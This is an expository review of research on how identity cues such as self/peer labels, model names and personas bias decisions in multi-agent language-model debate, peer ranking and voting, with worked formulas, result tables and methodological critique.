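# Identity Cues and Bias in Group Decisions Among Language-Model Agents

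## How groups of language-model agents decide, and where identity enters

A large language model is a program that answers or continues text. In a multi-agent system, several such programs exchange messages to decide together on the answer to an exam question, the best of several drafts, or which of them should lead, for example. Each running instance is an agent, with its own prompt (the instructions and material it receives before it writes) and its own message history. Two agents running on the same model can still disagree because the software picks each word partly at random.

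A model family is a line of models from one developer, such as Qwen, Gemma, GPT or Claude. Some groups are copies of one model, while others mix families from several providers. A persona is a role assigned by the prompt, and any model can play it. Choi, Zhu and Li (2025), in *When Identity Skews Debate*, turned copies of one model into a doctor, a psychologist, a mathematician, a programmer and a general assistant by changing a few sentences of instructions. The description an agent reads of itself or a peer therefore need not match the underlying model, and experimenters make use of this mismatch.

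### Three ways of reaching a decision

The procedure with the largest literature is multi-agent debate, which Du, Li and colleagues (2023), in *Improving Factuality and Reasoning in Language Models through Multiagent Debate*, put forward as a way to get better answers out of existing models. Each agent first answers alone. In the next round it reads its peers' answers, usually next to its own, and writes a new one. After a fixed number of rounds the most common answer wins. In the notation of Choi and colleagues, agent $i$ answers question $x$ at round $t$ with

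$$y_{i,t} = \pi_i(x;\, Y_{i,t-1},\, y_{i,t-1}),$$

where $\pi_i$ is the agent's partly random way of turning a prompt into an answer, $Y_{i,t-1}$ is the set of its peers' previous answers and $y_{i,t-1}$ is its own. The agent's own answer enters separately from the others, and this leaves room for it to count for more, or for less.

It is unclear how much discussion improves a group's answers. *Debate or Vote* (2025) models each round as a Bayesian update in which an agent adds the answers it reads to its existing belief. In this model, average accuracy is a martingale, meaning that its expected value after another round equals its current value. *Hear Both Sides* (2026) cites a matching empirical finding that a majority vote without debate can do as well as the full procedure. The Bayesian model assumes that agents give every answer equal weight, whoever wrote it. If they don't, discussion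 can lower accuracy.

In peer ranking, agents grade or order one another's answers, and the procedure pools the results. *CortexDebate* (2025) describes a version that does this in every round of a debate. The simplest version has no discussion. Saraf, Rezvani Boroujeni and colleagues (2025), in *Quantifying Label-Induced Bias in Large Language Model Self- and Cross-Evaluations*, had ChatGPT-4o, Gemini 2.5 Flash and Claude Sonnet 4 each write a blog post for each of ten titles. Each model then picked the best post for every title from a set that included its own.

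Agents can also hold an election. In *Beyond the Strongest LLM*, Tian, Zhang and colleagues (2025) had four agents from different model families elect an answer. At any step, an agent either proposes a new answer or votes for an existing one, and a new proposal restarts the voting. Once every agent has answered and voted, the agent whose answer won the majority reads everyone's contributions and writes the final reply. In *Prompted Identity Degrades Cooperation in Multi-Agent LLM Systems*, Del Giudice, Palma and colleagues (2026) gave groups of between nine and 25 agents no question to answer and had them choose a leader within 20 rounds. In each round, every agent casts a ballot and sends it, with a short message, to two peers of its choice. The group succeeds when one candidate holds at least three quarters of the ballots, which means seven in a group of nine. Because no candidate is the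 right one, an experimenter can test whether identity slowed the group down or split it, but not whether identity led it to a wrong answer.

### One question through a three-agent debate

Choi and colleagues print the complete prompts for several medical exam questions. One question is about a seven-month-old boy who drinks cow's-milk formula and still has watery diarrhoea after a bout of enteritis. Option (A) is fructose intolerance. Option (B), the correct answer, is transient lactase deficiency, a temporary shortage of the enzyme that digests milk sugar. One copy of Llama-8B answers (B). A second copy's reasoning also points to a problem with milk sugar, but it answers (A). Suppose a third copy joins them and answers (B), and call the three agent_1, agent_2 and agent_3.

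At the start of the second round each agent reads the question again. Below it, in the standard prompt, stands the line "This was your most recent opinion:", followed by the agent's own full response, reasoning included. Then comes "Based on the following other agents' opinions:" and the peers' responses, under headings such as "Agent Opinion 1". The prompt closes with an instruction to reason briefly and give an updated answer. All three agents thus read the same three texts, sorted differently:

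| Reader | Text marked as its own | Texts listed as other agents' opinions |
|---|---|---|
| agent_1 | its case for (B) | agent_2's case for (A), agent_3's case for (B) |
| agent_2 | its case for (A) | agent_1's case for (B), agent_3's case for (B) |
| agent_3 | its case for (B) | agent_1's case for (B), agent_2's case for (A) |

The anonymised prompt lists all the responses together in random order under the line "Based on the following opinions from agents:", with no separate paragraph for the reader's own view.

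In the published exchange, agent_1's only peer was agent_2. With identity labels, agent_1 repeated its argument and said (B) was correct, but then cited agent_2's suggestion and chose (A). Without labels, it compared the two opinions, judged that lactase deficiency was the better fit, and stayed with (B). In a group of three whose first-round answers favour (B) by two to one, the same switch by agent_1 would overturn a correct majority if the others kept their answers.

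A single exchange is weak evidence, especially since Choi and colleagues picked it as an illustration and ran the models at a sampling temperature of 1.0, which makes responses vary a good deal by chance. The two prompts also differ in where they place the agent's own answer. The standard prompt always puts it first, separate from the others, while the anonymised prompt shuffles it among them. Some of the difference in responses could therefore come from position rather than attribution.

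Other debate procedures change what the agents read. In *Talk Isn't Always Cheap* (2025), each agent gets its own earlier response and a summary of the others'. *Hear Both Sides* puts the previous round's majority answer at the top of every prompt, without attributing it to particular agents.

### Where identity enters

An identity cue is anything from which an agent can infer who produced a message. The main ones are these:

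- The self/peer label, such as the words "your most recent opinion".
- A model name beside an answer, for example "GPT-5".
- A personal name, which may suggest a gender or an ethnic background.
- A group tag, which several agents share. It can be a family name or an arbitrary token such as a colour.
- A persistent handle. "agent_3" means nothing at first sight, but if it stays with the same agent from round to round, readers can attach a track record to it.
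- Writing style: habits of phrasing, length and layout.
- Self-naming, where a model mentions in its message what it is. *STEMMA* (2026), a framework for testing whether models identify themselves correctly, distinguishes flat claims such as "I was built by X" from hedged guesses, role-play and hypotheticals. A filter that searches for flat claims would probably let many of the hints through.

Identity cues can be unintentional. Del Giudice and colleagues point out that an agent's identity is often a configuration detail that reaches its peers through system prompts, agent names or message headers.

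Removing names from a ballot does not remove every cue to who wrote each answer. Tian and colleagues replaced model names with "agent1", "agent2" and so on, and argued that this made voting effectively identity-agnostic because their agents keep no memory from one task to the next. That prevents a handle from gaining a reputation across tasks, but writing style could still identify an agent. An agent could also recognize its own answer by matching the words on the ballot, if its history within the task still contains what it wrote. The voting prompt in *Voting or Consensus?* (Kaesberg, Becker and colleagues, 2025) contains no names and labels the answers "Solution 1", "Solution 2" and "Solution 3". However, the template fills these slots in the agents' order, so a slot number would work as a handle if that order stayed fixed over repeated votes.

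### Why experimenters hide identities

One reason to hide agents' identities is to protect the decision from bias. Peer review has a similar problem, since a referee may go easy on a famous author. Referees know who wrote a paper in single-blind review but not in double-blind review, and *Reviewer bias in single- versus double-blind peer review* (Tomkins, Zhang and Heavlin, 2017) compared the two in an experiment. An agent may likewise defer to a famous model or to whatever carries the label "other agents". Choi and colleagues anonymise debates because they want agents to respond to arguments rather than to speakers.

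The evidence on blind peer review supports only modest expectations for hiding identities. Information Matters' *Does Double-blind Peer Review Reduce Bias?* compares papers from before and after a switch to double-blind review in 2018. Ratings for the most-cited third of research groups fell, though not by enough to change acceptance rates much, and the least-cited third did not benefit. Because the papers come from different periods, other changes may have contributed to these results. A more recent field study compared blinded and unblinded review of submissions to a single conference, and UKSG's *Blinded versus unblinded review* (2025) describes the study's findings on fairness as "more complicated than many expect".

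The other motive is to separate an argument's effect on a vote from the effect of the name attached to it. In *Structured but Fragile* (2026), four models graded strategies for defending computer systems. With neutral names, a poor strategy averaged 1.76, between "Very Bad" and "Bad". When the experimenters renamed it "optimal defender", its average rose to 3.44, between "Average" and "Good", and all four models showed this pattern. Without neutral names, such grades would reflect both the quality of the strategies and the wording of their names.

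These motives call for hiding different amounts of information. Someone who runs a system and fears bias has reason to remove every cue the agents don't need. An experimenter usually wants to remove exactly one cue and keep the rest constant. Del Giudice and colleagues, for instance, show each message's sender in all conditions and change only the sender's family label, so that any difference between conditions can be attributed to the label.

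### Shown, hidden and false labels

In the basic experiment, agents see the true label, no label, or a false one, while the text or the model that writes it stays the same. Germani and Spitale (2025), in *Source framing triggers systematic evaluation bias in Large Language Models*, provide an example outside group decisions. Four models wrote 4,800 short statements on 24 contested topics. The same models then rated their agreement with every statement under ten conditions, with no source, one of four descriptions of a human author, or one of five model authors, for a total of 192,000 ratings. Since the wording never changes, a difference between a model's ratings of the same statement must come from the attribution or from randomness in the model, and averaging over thousands of statements removes most of the randomness. In one case, Deepseek Reasoner, a Chinese model, rated its agreement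 with a statement for Taiwanese independence, actually written by Grok 2, at 85% when the source was "a person" and 0% when it was "a person from China".

An experiment that compares only true labels with hidden ones can show that disclosing names changes the outcome, but not why. Working alone, GPT-5 solved 84.8% of the graduate-level science questions that Tian and colleagues used, and Claude Sonnet 4 solved 68.2%. If votes shift from Claude's answers to GPT-5's once the names appear, the voters may be using the fact that GPT-5 is more accurate on average, which they could not learn from the text of the answers. Or they may favor the name "GPT-5" whatever answer appears under it. Because true labels always match each name to the model that wrote the answer, the vote counts look the same in either case. The operator of a system may need to know only that disclosure changed the outcome.

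A false label separates the effect of a name from the author's real merits. Suppose Claude's answer is left unchanged but labeled as GPT-5's. If the votes follow the name, then the name itself affects votes, but if they stay with the answer, the name has little effect of its own.

This still does not show that the voters are prejudiced, because a voter with good reason to trust GPT-5 on physics will also trust an answer falsely labelled as GPT-5's. Accuracy helps distinguish prejudice from justified trust. If true names raise the share of correct decisions above the hidden-label level and false names push it below, the names carried usable information. Neutral labels help too. Del Giudice and colleagues repeated their labelled and mislabelled conditions with colours in place of model family names, to remove any reputation a family name might carry.

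When all agents are copies of one model with the same persona, as in the main experiments of Choi and colleagues, an agent's own answer is on average no more likely to be right than its peer's, so even accurate "self" and "peer" labels don't help predict which answer is right. Comparing decisions made with the labels shown and hidden is then a much clearer test of bias, because a lasting preference for either label cannot reflect a difference in skill.

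The blog-post experiment of Saraf and colleagues changed all three models' names at once in its false-label conditions, which makes it hard to tell which name affected a judge's choice. They used no labels, true labels and two rotations of false labels, so that each model's posts appeared under every model's name. As a judge, Claude chose its own posts 46.7% of the time without labels, 60% under its own name and 18.5% under Gemini's. This is a large change for identical posts, although it is based on only ten titles. But when Claude's posts were labelled "Gemini", ChatGPT's were labelled "Claude". Because the judge had to pick one winner, it may have been avoiding the name "Gemini" or favouring the name "Claude". Relabelling one post at a time would separate these two explanations.

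In interacting groups, the texts cannot be held fixed, because agents write new messages after seeing the labels. Del Giudice and colleagues instead hold the models constant and shuffle the family names among them. They then check whether the alliances that form match the displayed names or the underlying models. A match with the displayed names rules out similarity between the models as the explanation. It doesn't show how the names affect alliances, because each agent also sees a false label for itself and may write differently as a result. An experimenter would have to swap the labels on messages already written to find out whether the labels change how agents write or how they read each other's messages.

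## Own answer or peer's answer: labels in debate

The simplest identity cue in a debate marks whether an answer is the agent's own previous answer or a peer's. It doesn't include a name or reputation, and among copies of one model it gives no information about skill. Choi and colleagues presented a detailed study of this cue at ACL, a computational linguistics conference, in July 2026.

The study compares the two prompts from the case of the infant with diarrhoea. The standard prompt marks the agent's own previous response, while the anonymised prompt lists both responses in random order without saying who wrote them.

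### Conformity and obstinacy

In the main experiments, five agents answer each question, and each agent then reads the answer of a single peer. Only disagreements count, because an agent that already agrees with its peer can't reveal which of the two answers it is following. For agent $i$ with peer $j$, write $a$ for the agent's previous answer, $b$ for the peer's, and $y$ for the agent's next answer. The two rates are

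$$\text{Conformity} = P(y = b \mid a \neq b),$$

$$\text{Obstinacy} = P(y = a \mid a \neq b).$$

The conformity rate is how often the agent adopts the peer's previous answer, and the obstinacy rate is how often it repeats its own. The two rates can add up to less than one because the agent can give a third answer. On school arithmetic problems, Llama-8B adopted the peer's number in 38.6% of disagreements and repeated its own in 21.7%, so it did neither in about 40%.

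The difference $\Delta$ is conformity minus obstinacy. A positive $\Delta$ may reflect deference to the peer, or the agent may have been unsure of its own answer and found the peer's more convincing. Choi and colleagues use a model of belief to distinguish these explanations.

### Splitting belief from identity

In the model, an agent has a certain amount of belief mass on each possible answer. Call the mass on answer $k$ $\alpha_k$. To respond, the agent draws a list of probabilities from a Dirichlet distribution, a standard distribution over lists of probabilities that sum to one, with the masses as its parameters. It then draws an answer using those probabilities. Averaged over the first draw, the chance of answer $k$ is simply its share of the total mass:

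$$P(y = k) = \frac{\alpha_k}{\sum_m \alpha_m}.$$

Reading a response adds mass to the answer it contains. The agent's own response adds $w_i$ and the peer's adds $w_j$. These are the identity weights. When the two answers differ, the update is

$$\alpha_a \to \alpha_a + w_i, \qquad \alpha_b \to \alpha_b + w_j,$$

and the masses on all other answers stay as they were. The conformity rate is the new share of mass on the peer's answer and the obstinacy rate is the new share on the agent's own. With $S$ for the total mass after reading, and $\alpha_a$ and $\alpha_b$ for the masses before it, subtracting one rate from the other gives

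$$\Delta = \frac{1}{S}\Big[\underbrace{(\alpha_b - \alpha_a)}_{\text{belief difference}} + \underbrace{(w_j - w_i)}_{\text{identity bias}}\Big].$$

The belief difference is how much more weight the agent gave the peer's answer than its own before reading anything. The identity bias is the further difference caused by labeling which answer is the agent's and which is the peer's.

Suppose an agent starts with a mass of 3 on its own answer, 2 on the peer's, and 0 on any other answer. With the labels shown, it gives its own response a weight of 1 and the peer's a weight of 3. With the labels hidden, it gives both responses a weight of 2. The total mass after the agent reads the responses is 9 in both cases.

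| | Mass on own answer | Mass on peer's answer | Obstinacy | Conformity | $\Delta$ |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Labels shown | 3 + 1 = 4 | 2 + 3 = 5 | 4/9 | 5/9 | 1/9 |
| Labels hidden | 3 + 2 = 5 | 2 + 2 = 4 | 5/9 | 4/9 | −1/9 |

The Identity Bias Coefficient (IBC) is $\Delta$ with labels shown minus $\Delta$ with labels hidden. Here the belief difference is the same in both rows and cancels, leaving $(w_j - w_i)/S = (3-1)/9 = 2/9$. A positive IBC means the labels pushed the agent towards its peer's answer, and a negative IBC means they pushed it towards its own.

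This formula for the IBC holds only if hiding the labels leaves the total weight unchanged. If the agent gave each unlabelled response a weight of 1, the total would be 7, $\Delta$ would be −1/7, and the IBC would be 0.25 rather than 0.22. In the experiments, the IBC is calculated by subtracting observed rates, so it also reflects any other differences between the two prompts.

### Results for five models

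Choi and colleagues tested five open models with 7 to 32 billion parameters, all much smaller than the leading systems of 2026. They used 198 graduate-level science questions (GPQA), 272 professional medicine questions (MMLU), 300 sentence completions (HellaSwag) and 300 school arithmetic problems (GSM8K). The table gives the IBC after the first round of discussion, followed in brackets by $\Delta$ with labels shown and $\Delta$ with labels hidden. Some IBC values differ slightly from the exact difference between the two $\Delta$ values.

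| Model | Science | Medicine | Sentence completion | Arithmetic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-8B | 0.098 (0.124, 0.026) | 0.307 (0.151, −0.157) | 0.252 (0.261, 0.009) | 0.080 (0.169, 0.089) |
| Mistral-7B | 0.087 (0.005, −0.082) | −0.015 (−0.082, −0.067) | 0.100 (0.036, −0.064) | −0.145 (−0.302, −0.157) |
| Qwen-7B | 0.331 (0.392, 0.061) | 0.408 (0.435, 0.027) | 0.539 (0.507, −0.032) | 0.220 (0.124, −0.096) |
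| Qwen-32B | 0.262 (0.298, 0.036) | 0.584 (0.608, 0.024) | 0.311 (0.392, 0.081) | 0.092 (0.036, −0.054) |
| GPT-OSS-20B | 0.076 (0.040, −0.036) | 0.200 (0.236, 0.036) | 0.249 (0.180, −0.069) | 0.079 (0.190, 0.111) |

The IBC is positive in 18 of the 20 cases. Qwen-32B has the largest $\Delta$, on the medical questions. With labels shown, it adopted the peer's answer in 80.0% of disagreements and kept its own in 19.2%. With labels hidden, the split was 51.2% to 48.8%, and $\Delta$ fell from 0.608 to 0.024.

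The size of the effect depends on the model. Averaged over the four benchmarks, the IBC is 0.37 for Qwen-7B and 0.31 for Qwen-32B, but 0.18 for Llama-8B, 0.15 for GPT-OSS-20B and 0.01 for Mistral-7B. Mistral-7B also has the only two negative values. When the labels were visible, its agents kept their own arithmetic answers in 53.5% of disagreements and adopted the peer's in 23.3%.

The anonymised figures serve as a check on the experiment, because in theory $\Delta$ should average zero over many questions. Copies of one model wrote both texts, and the prompt shuffles them, so nothing in the prompt marks either text as the reader's own. Of the twenty values, ten are positive and ten are negative, and their mean is close to zero, at −0.02.

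Llama-8B's −0.157 on the medical questions is harder to explain. Agents favoured their own earlier answers by 54.9% to 39.2% without being told which answers were theirs. The results table has no margins of error, but the sample size allows a rough estimate. Five agents and 272 questions make 1,360 chances to disagree. If disagreements were independent, a gap this large would be within two standard errors of zero only if there were fewer than about 150 of them. Answers to the same question aren't independent, so the true margin is wider and the gap could still be due to chance. If it isn't, some difference between the two texts survived the anonymisation.

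This affects the size of the IBC. Llama-8B's value of 0.307 on medicine is the highest outside the two Qwen models only because the subtraction adds 0.157 to a labelled gap of 0.151. Against the theoretical baseline of zero, the effect of the labels on Llama-8B would be half as large, and Mistral's 0.087 on science would shrink to 0.005. The number of positive cases would still be 18.

Choi and colleagues also fitted the belief model to three sets of debates. For Qwen-7B, the fitted $\Delta$ was 0.452 on medicine, close to the observed 0.435, and 0.483 on science, where the observed value was 0.392. They appear to have compared the model with the same debates they fitted it to, which shows that it can describe the data but not that it can predict new debates. For Llama-8B's anonymised medical debates, the fitted $\Delta$ was −0.174. If the weights are equal in those debates, the gap can only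 come from a belief difference under the model, and that difference should average out between identical agents.

### Lost answers, corrected answers and accuracy

Following a peer is harmful only when the peer is wrong, so Choi and colleagues track harmful and helpful switches separately. The subversion rate is how often an agent with the right answer ends up wrong after reading a peer's wrong answer. The correction rate is how often an agent with a wrong answer ends up right after reading a peer's right answer. For Qwen-32B on medical questions, hiding the labels cut the subversion rate by 64.3% and the correction rate by 14.9%.

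Each percentage is relative to its own starting rate, so one can't be subtracted from the other, but the published figures allow a rough reconstruction of the underlying rates. If exactly one agent was right in every disagreement and agents never chose a third answer, the conformity rates of 80.0% and 51.2% imply that removing the labels reduced subversion from about 68% to 24% and correction from about 92% to 78%. Half the agents in these disagreements start out right, so the share ending up right would have risen from about 62% to 77%. These numbers are approximate because both agents are sometimes wrong, but they suggest that the agents judged better without labels on these questions.

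Choi and colleagues report, however, that anonymisation left group accuracy "largely unchanged" for Qwen-7B, Qwen-32B and GPT-OSS-20B. One possible reason is that on many questions the agents all agree, or start with a majority large enough to survive a few of them switching answers.

In the earlier *Debate or Vote* model, discussion doesn't change expected accuracy. Choi and colleagues prove that this still holds with unequal identity weights, provided that all agents draw their answers from the same distribution. For example, if two agents defer completely to each other and only one is right, they swap answers, and the group still has one right answer. Under the same condition, hiding the labels can't raise expected accuracy.

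The reconstructed rates don't match the proof well. In the model, hiding the labels should prevent as many corrections as subversions, but in the reconstruction, subversion falls by about 44 percentage points and correction by about 14. The model treats a response as a vote for an answer and ignores the quality of the argument. If agents compare arguments more carefully when they don't know which one is their own, as in the published example of the infant, the model would not capture that effect.

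Anonymisation can also fail. Choi and colleagues examined five science questions on which Llama-8B kept a correct answer in the standard debate but lost it in the anonymised one. In four, the agent weighed the responses evenly and chose the wrong answer. In the fifth, it reasoned at length but never stated a final answer. They attribute these cases to weaknesses of the model, though an agent that stuck to its own answer would have avoided the first four.

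### A second round, different personas and more peers

Debates usually last longer than one round. When Choi and colleagues measured the IBC again after the second round, it had risen consistently across the models and benchmarks, and they conclude that the bias accumulates. Two rounds are limited evidence for that conclusion. The second measurement also covers a different set of disagreements, because many have disappeared by then and those that remain will differ between the labelled and anonymised debates.

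In another test, the five agents had different personas, such as doctor and programmer. On the medical questions, the IBC fell from 0.408 to 0.374 for Qwen-7B, from 0.584 to 0.390 for Qwen-32B, and from 0.200 to 0.122 for GPT-OSS-20B. Choi and colleagues suggest that variety among agents weakens the bias. For Qwen-7B, though, $\Delta$ with labels shown rose slightly, from 0.435 to 0.457, and the IBC fell only because $\Delta$ with labels hidden rose more, from 0.027 to 0.083.

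The paper calls these groups "heterogeneous", but all the agents in each group ran on the same model. The test therefore doesn't show what happens when the agents come from different model families.

One objection to anonymisation is that it might stop agents from listening to an expert, such as the doctor persona. With Qwen-7B on the medical questions, agents who disagreed with the doctor adopted its answer in 52.2% of cases with labels and 34.8% without. Agents who disagreed with the general assistant adopted its answer more often, in 64.3% of cases with labels and 42.9% without. Hiding the labels reduced both rates by a third, so it did not reduce deference to the doctor any more than to the assistant.

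We can learn little about real experts from this result, as Choi and colleagues acknowledge. Both personas answered about 80% of the questions correctly on their own, so there was no reason to prefer the doctor. The printed prompts label a peer's response "Agent Opinion 1" and omit its persona, so an agent reading it could recognise the doctor only from what it wrote. The sample may also be very small. The four rates match 12/23, 8/23, 9/14 and 6/14 to the precision given, so they could come from as few as 23 disagreements with the doctor and 14 with the assistant. Testing whether groups benefit from knowing who is better informed would require agents with a real gap in knowledge.

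The paper is inconsistent about larger groups. The main text says that identity bias "can compound as the number of peers increases", but the appendix reports that Qwen-7B's IBC was lower on every benchmark with four disagreeing peers than with one.

The two statements make sense if they refer to different quantities. In the model for several peers, where $n_D$ peers disagree with the agent and $n_A$ agree, the term labelled identity-driven bias becomes $(n_D - n_A)w - w_i$. If the agent weighs every response equally, so that $w_i = w$, then with four peers who disagree and none who agree the term is $3w$. This is positive even though the agent has no preference for anyone's label, because the term also includes the influence of the majority.

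The IBC removes most of that pull, because the majority is just as large when the labels are hidden. The earlier example can be extended to four peers who all give the same answer. With labels shown, the peer answer has a mass of 2 + 12 = 14 and the agent's own has 4, so $\Delta$ is 10/18, or 0.56. With labels hidden and the same total weight spread evenly over the five responses, the masses are 12.4 and 5.6, and $\Delta$ is 0.38. The pressure to switch is much greater than with a single peer, but the IBC has fallen from 0.22 to 0.18. For someone running a large group, the number of peers on each side could matter more than the labels.

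### Position, wording and the label itself

Anonymisation changes more than whether agents can tell whose answer is whose. The standard prompt always puts the agent's own answer first, so a tendency to favour the last answer would produce a positive IBC even if agents ignored the labels.

The two prompts also differ in wording. In the standard prompt, the instruction to consider "these agents' opinions" in an updated response comes right after the peer's response. An agent could reasonably read this as asking it to revise its answer in light of the peer's, with its own earlier answer as background. In the anonymised prompt, the same instruction covers both responses. The IBC may therefore count some instruction-following as deference.

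*When Order Matters* (2026) uses a differently worded debate prompt, which presents the other agents' reasoning as "additional advice" and instructs the agent to examine its own solution along with theirs. The agents also answer in turn, so the second reads the first one's response before giving its own, and the third reads both earlier responses. A peer can therefore influence an agent before that agent has given any answer, and an IBC based on changed answers would miss that influence.

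In *Who Convinced Whom?*, Batra, Thukral and colleagues (2026) ran a cleaner test on three-agent debates. They swapped the texts in two slots of the prompt, one for the agent's own latest opinion and one for a disagreeing peer's, and left the rest of the prompt unchanged. Each response kept its exact wording, but the agent now saw the peer's response as its own and vice versa. They repeated the swap with the own-answer slot before the peers' responses and after them, which separates the effect of the label from that of position.

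The model chose an option immediately after reading, before writing any reasoning. The outcome is the log-odds between its probabilities for the two competing answers, $m = \log p(Y) - \log p(X)$, where $Y$ is the peer's answer and $X$ the agent's. Position shifted $m$ by 0.03 or less. Labelling a text as the agent's own raised the log-odds of that text's answer by 0.75 for Qwen3.5-9B, 1.09 for Llama-3.1-8B and 1.30 for Gemma-4-E4B, which multiplies the odds by about 2.1, 3.0 and 3.7.

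Position had a negligible effect, so order is unlikely to explain the IBC, at least in models like these. A smaller check in *Not All Flips Are Conformity* (Hao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) also found little effect of order. Shuffling the peers' answers among themselves changed the measure of conformity only from 29.2% to 27.2%, although the check did not move the agent's own answer.

A bigger problem is that the studies disagree on the direction of the label effect. Batra and colleagues found that agents favour text labelled as their own, whereas Choi and colleagues found that labels mostly push agents towards the peer. Different models can't fully explain this, because both groups tested Llama-3.1-8B. Its IBC was positive on all four benchmarks, but it clearly preferred its own label in the exchange test.

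The results may conflict partly because the groups measured answers at different points. Choi and colleagues counted final answers, after the agent had written out its reasoning, while Batra and colleagues measured the label effect before any reasoning. In a separate test, Batra and colleagues found that when Llama changed its answer during a debate, its choice before reasoning matched the new answer only 52.4% of the time. Many of its switches therefore appeared only as it wrote. A model might at first favour the answer labelled as its own, then switch to the peer's answer while reasoning, especially if the prompt tells it to consider other agents' opinions.

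That remains a guess, because the experiments also differ in their prompts, questions and number of peers. Batra and colleagues, for example, included moral dilemmas and requests that a model ought to refuse. Swapping the labels in Choi and colleagues' prompts and letting the agents reason to a final answer would resolve much of the uncertainty. Until then, the evidence supports the claim that own/peer labels affect answers, but not a general claim that they make agents defer to their peers.

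### Changing an answer without deferring to a label

With the labels hidden, agents in the experiments of Choi and colleagues still switched to the peer's answer in 30% to 54% of disagreements. These switches need not reflect peer influence. If an agent ignored the discussion and answered again from scratch, its new answer would match the peer's earlier one as often as its own over many questions, because the peer is a copy of the same model. Conformity and obstinacy would then be equal, and both could be close to one half.

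Measuring peer influence therefore requires a condition without peers. Hao and colleagues gave five GPT-4o agents 4,900 exam questions and followed up on 1,040 on which the agents disagreed. Each agent answered those questions again in three separate conditions. The agents changed 37.0% of their answers when they reconsidered without any peer information, 46.9% when they saw their peers' choices, and 50.6% when they also saw their peers' full reasoning.

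More than half of the changes that followed exposure to the peers' choices came from agents that also changed their answers when they reconsidered without seeing those choices. Hao and colleagues therefore count a switch as "strict conformity" only if the agent kept its answer on reconsidering but adopted a peer's answer after seeing the choices. This happened in 960 of 3,277 eligible cases (29.3%). Reconsideration was tested with a single call, so an agent that kept its answer might have changed it on another try.

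Asking a model to answer again can itself change the answer. Hao and colleagues found that, on a set of science questions, GPT-4o changed 8.8% of its answers when told to answer again and 16.7% when told to reconsider, with the rest of the prompt unchanged. The rate varies more between models than between wordings. On the exam questions, DeepSeek-V4-Flash changed 11.9% of its answers without seeing peers' choices, and Qwen3-Plus changed 74.1%. Seeing the peers' choices lowered Qwen3-Plus's rate to 47.8%.

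The IBC is partly protected from this problem because both prompts ask for an updated answer, so random changes should largely cancel in the subtraction. The conformity rate alone has no such protection. A related measure in *A Diagnostic Study of Multi-Agent LLMs for Real-World Debates* (Pitre, Srivastava and colleagues, 2026) has the same problem. On multiple-choice questions, it counts an agent as responsive when the agent switches to an answer with more support among the other agents than its old one had. An agent that changes its mind on its own and happens to land on a more popular answer would also count as responsive.

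With random changes excluded, the number of peers on each side has a large effect. Hao and colleagues took agents that had started with a wrong answer and kept it on reconsidering, and showed each one the choices of four constructed peers. They varied how many peers gave the right answer, and no peer shared the agent's answer unless the design required it. The share of agents that ended up right was 5.6% with no correct peer, 14.0% with one, 61.2% with two and 89.2% with three. A strong response to numbers isn't necessarily a bias, because an agent has good reason to take a majority seriously. It also doesn't depend on a difference between "self" and "peer" labels.

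In *The Cost of Consensus*, Bertalanič and Fortuna (2026) ran teams of ten identical agents on difficult mathematics and knowledge questions, and varied how many peers' answers each agent could read. Conformity was already high when agents could read two peers' answers, and agents adopted the most common answer in up to 85.5% of cases. Debate was no more accurate than having agents revise their answers alone, and it used 2.1 to 3.4 times as many tokens (the units of text that models process).

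Conformity of this kind can lead a whole group to a biased decision without any identity cue. *Emergence of Biased Consensus in Multi-Agent LLM Debates* (2026) explains such decisions with a model borrowed from physics, whose inputs are the agents' initial bias, their tendency to conform and the randomness of their answers. Once conformity passes a threshold, a small shared bias becomes a collective norm. In this model, hiding labels would help only to the extent that it reduced conformity.

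The damage may not show up in average accuracy. Batra and colleagues compared debates with agents who revised alone for the same number of rounds. Debate raised the share of questions on which all three agents agreed on a wrong answer by between 3.1 and 7.4 percentage points. They also estimated how many independent voters the group was worth, using

$$n_{\text{eff}} = \frac{3}{1 + 2\rho},$$

where $\rho$ is the correlation between the agents' being right or wrong on the same question. On questions that had initially divided the group, three agents were worth between 1.02 and 1.07 independent voters after twelve rounds of debate, against 1.70 to 2.10 when they worked alone. Those debates used own/peer labels throughout. An anonymised version would show whether removing the labels preserves any of the lost independence, which accuracy figures like those of Choi and colleagues can't reveal.

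## Model names on the ballot

The labels "self" and "peer" show an agent which answer it wrote. A model name can also show this, and it adds whatever reputation the model has. Copies of one model share the same reputation, so testing the effect of reputation requires different models. Tian and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro, GPT-5, Grok 4 and Claude Sonnet 4 vote on answers to the 198 graduate-level science questions in GPQA-Diamond.

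### How the vote works

The agents post answers and cast votes without taking turns. They may vote for their own answers, and they give a reason for each vote. A new answer clears all votes and restarts the voting. For example, if Gemini and Grok have both voted for Gemini's answer and Claude then posts a corrected calculation, Gemini and Grok must look at the updated set and either vote again or post new answers. No agent may post a duplicate of an existing answer.

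With four voters, a majority requires three votes. If two answers tie, whichever agent comes first in the system's configuration wins. The winner writes the group's final reply.

The anonymous ballot labels the answers "agent1", "agent2" and so on, while the identified ballot uses model names such as "GPT-5" or "Claude". Tian and colleagues also varied whether agents could see the votes already cast. Their default setting hid both the names and the votes, and each experiment revealed only one of the two.

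### What changed when the names appeared

| | Names hidden | Names shown |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-5's votes for its own answer | 81.0% | 88.4% |
| Questions on which GPT-5 won | 29.8% | 40.9% |
| Questions that ended in a tie | 14.1% | 23.2% |

With model names on the ballot, self-voting rose for three of the four agents, and most for GPT-5. GPT-5 won 81 questions, up from 59, while Claude and Grok won less often. Ties rose from 28 to 46, and 43 of the 46 involved at least two agents that had voted for themselves, compared with 22 of the 28 on the anonymous ballot. Self-voting makes ties more likely because once three agents vote for themselves, no answer can get three votes.

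GPT-5's extra votes for itself can't account for all of its extra wins. The share of its votes that it cast for itself rose by 7.4 percentage points, which is about 15 votes if it cast one final vote per question. Even if each of those votes had turned a loss into a win, about seven of the 22 additional wins would remain unexplained. Other agents may have switched their votes to GPT-5 when they saw its name. The tie-breaking rule could also have contributed, because it was applied more often and favours agents listed early in the configuration. Tian and colleagues don't report that order or who voted for whom.

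The differences are also fairly uncertain. If the two ballots are treated as independent samples of 198 questions, each difference in the table is slightly more than two standard errors. Answering and voting happen together, so the agents could post different answers under each ballot, and some of the change may come from those answers. The paper's significance tests compare the group's accuracy with that of single models and don't cover the ballots.

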